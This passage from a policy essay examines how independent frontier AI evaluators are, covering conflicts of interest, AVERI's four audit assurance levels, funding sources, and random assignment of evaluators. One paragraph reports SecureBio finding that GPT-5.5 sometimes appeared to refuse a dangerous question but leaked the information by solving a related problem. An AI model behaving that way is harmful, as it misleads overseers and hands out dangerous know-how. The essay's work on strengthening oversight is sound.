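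The letter's first condition is that an evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it evaluates. Anthropic's first embedded partner, announced in mid-September, was the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. If Accenture's evaluation team found a serious danger, the finding might hurt sales that the team's colleagues were trying to make. Neither company's press release mentioned this potential conflict. Readers have no easy way to rule out that the team would hold back, though the business tie doesn't show that it would.

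The letter doesn't specify who should choose the evaluators, and it allows a developer to pay them as long as the money doesn't depend on the findings. A developer could meet that condition and still hire the most lenient of five honest evaluators. Hiring several evaluators would help only if the developer didn't choose them all for their leniency.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least signal potential conflicts of interest. However, a reader who learns that the developer paid for a report knows to be cautious, but not how much to discount the result.

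### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much trust an audit deserves. The proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and contributors at many other organisations. Brundage, who co-founded AVERI, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a non-profit think tank that aims to make outside auditing of advanced AI effective and universal.

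| Level | What auditors do | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Spend a few weeks on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Spend months repeating some internal tests, reading records and interviewing staff | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
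| AAL-3 | Keep continuous access for years and examine any area of concern | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with surprise inspections and several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The proposal calls these cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. An AAL-2 audit could detect that a developer had published only its most favourable tests, which an AAL-1 audit might miss.

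The proposal's strictest independence rules apply only at the upper levels. AAL-3 requires payment to come from someone other than the company, and AAL-4 requires several independently selected teams. In January 2026, the proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. AAL-2 relies on weaker protections, such as a waiting period before people move between a company and its auditor, and limits on how much an auditor earns from one client.

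Other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. Such limits are hard to meet in an industry this small. An evaluator that earned equal fees from six AI developers, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need to take on other kinds of work. It calls for progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026, but doesn't recommend a particular one.

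### Who could pay instead

Every source of money leaves some pressure on the evaluator:

| Source of support | Example | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs | Losing the next contract |
| Developer's computing credits, without a fee | METR uses companies' models free of charge | Losing access |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individuals fund METR | Keeping donors |
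| Pooled levy | Developers would pay into a fund run by an industry or independent body | Pleasing whoever runs the fund |
| Government | Britain funds AISI | Political interference |

Evaluators sometimes publish criticism of a model even when its developer pays them. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A separate division of SecureBio, which works on detecting disease outbreaks, was then waiting to hear about a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, and later received $17.2 million. SecureBio still published several concerns about the model. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave away the information by solving a closely related problem. The case counts against the idea that payment silences evaluators, but readers can't tell whether SecureBio softened any of its criticism.

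METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid company money. It is funded mainly by donations and won't accept them from employees of leading AI companies. It still competes with those companies for staff, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Donations may also bias METR toward finding danger, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to fund a group that looks for it. METR's conclusion that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low is some evidence that it doesn't just tell these donors what they expect to hear.

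A levy of 0.1% of revenue could raise plenty of money. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $500,000, about the price of an AAL-1 audit, and one with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million, enough for several of the most expensive audits. But if developers still chose their own evaluators and the fund only paid the bill, they could keep choosing the same lenient ones. Central payment needs to be combined with independent assignment of evaluators, as it was in Gujarat.

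*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that insurers could pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate audit. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer that has capped its payout at $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether the damage would be $2 billion or $200 billion.

Governments can fund evaluators without developers' money. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which made it much larger than METR or Apollo. Governments can also hire outside groups, such as the consortium including SecureBio that won a three-year European Commission contract to help assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun testing models on data it keeps from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model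 Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though companies decide whether to submit a model.

However, public money didn't protect CAISI from the White House order to stop publishing. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that governments struggle to retain enough experts and keep up with the industry. It prefers private auditors under public supervision, so that no single institution controls all the checking.

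### The developers' case for choosing

Developers have good reasons to care who evaluates their models. An evaluator may handle hazardous biology questions or a model without safeguards, and a leak could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure and fit for purpose. Competence also matters, because an evaluator that can't get a model to use its tools properly may wrongly report that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

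Random assignment could also give a developer an evaluator that had just spent a month working at a rival company. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that sharing auditors could spread secrets between companies, even unintentionally.

Evaluators reply that they can protect a developer's secrets even when the developer didn't choose the evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies already trust financial auditors and security testers with sensitive material under similar restrictions. An independent body could check evaluators' security and skills in advance, and each developer would then have to accept any evaluator it approved.

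A compromise would let the developer reject one evaluator before the random draw. If it rejected the strictest of the five in the earlier example, a draw from the other four would miss 35% of dangerous models on average, compared with 30% for a draw from all five and 50% if the developer chose freely. The developer could still exclude a team with a real conflict of interest, and having to publish its reason would discourage it from using the veto to avoid a strict evaluator.

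The developers' argument about competence is harder to answer while so few teams are qualified. A skilled evaluator chosen by a developer may find more than an unskilled one assigned by a regulator. Training more evaluators would weaken this argument over time and make random assignment more useful.

### Testing the question directly

An experiment could show how much the developer's choice matters. Two teams would test each model, one chosen by the developer and one drawn at random from a list of qualified evaluators. Both would get the same access and time, and neither would see the other's results until both had finished. A third team would check any disagreement, since the stricter evaluator might be raising false alarms.

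Suppose both teams find a dangerous ability in 15% of models, only the assigned team finds one in another 25%, and only the chosen team finds one in another 5%. The experiment would need about 57 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the teams. If only one team tested each model, it would need about 160. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so having both teams test every model would be possible within a few years if governments and companies took part.

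To separate the effect of choosing an evaluator from the effect of paying it, the organisers could also decide at random whether the developer or a central fund paid each team. They would have to let developers hire the winning teams again, because the hope of future work may cause the bias. If chosen and assigned teams found the same dangers whoever paid, developers could reasonably keep choosing their evaluators. If assigned teams found more dangers and the third team confirmed them, readers should give less weight to an all-clear from an evaluator the developer picked.
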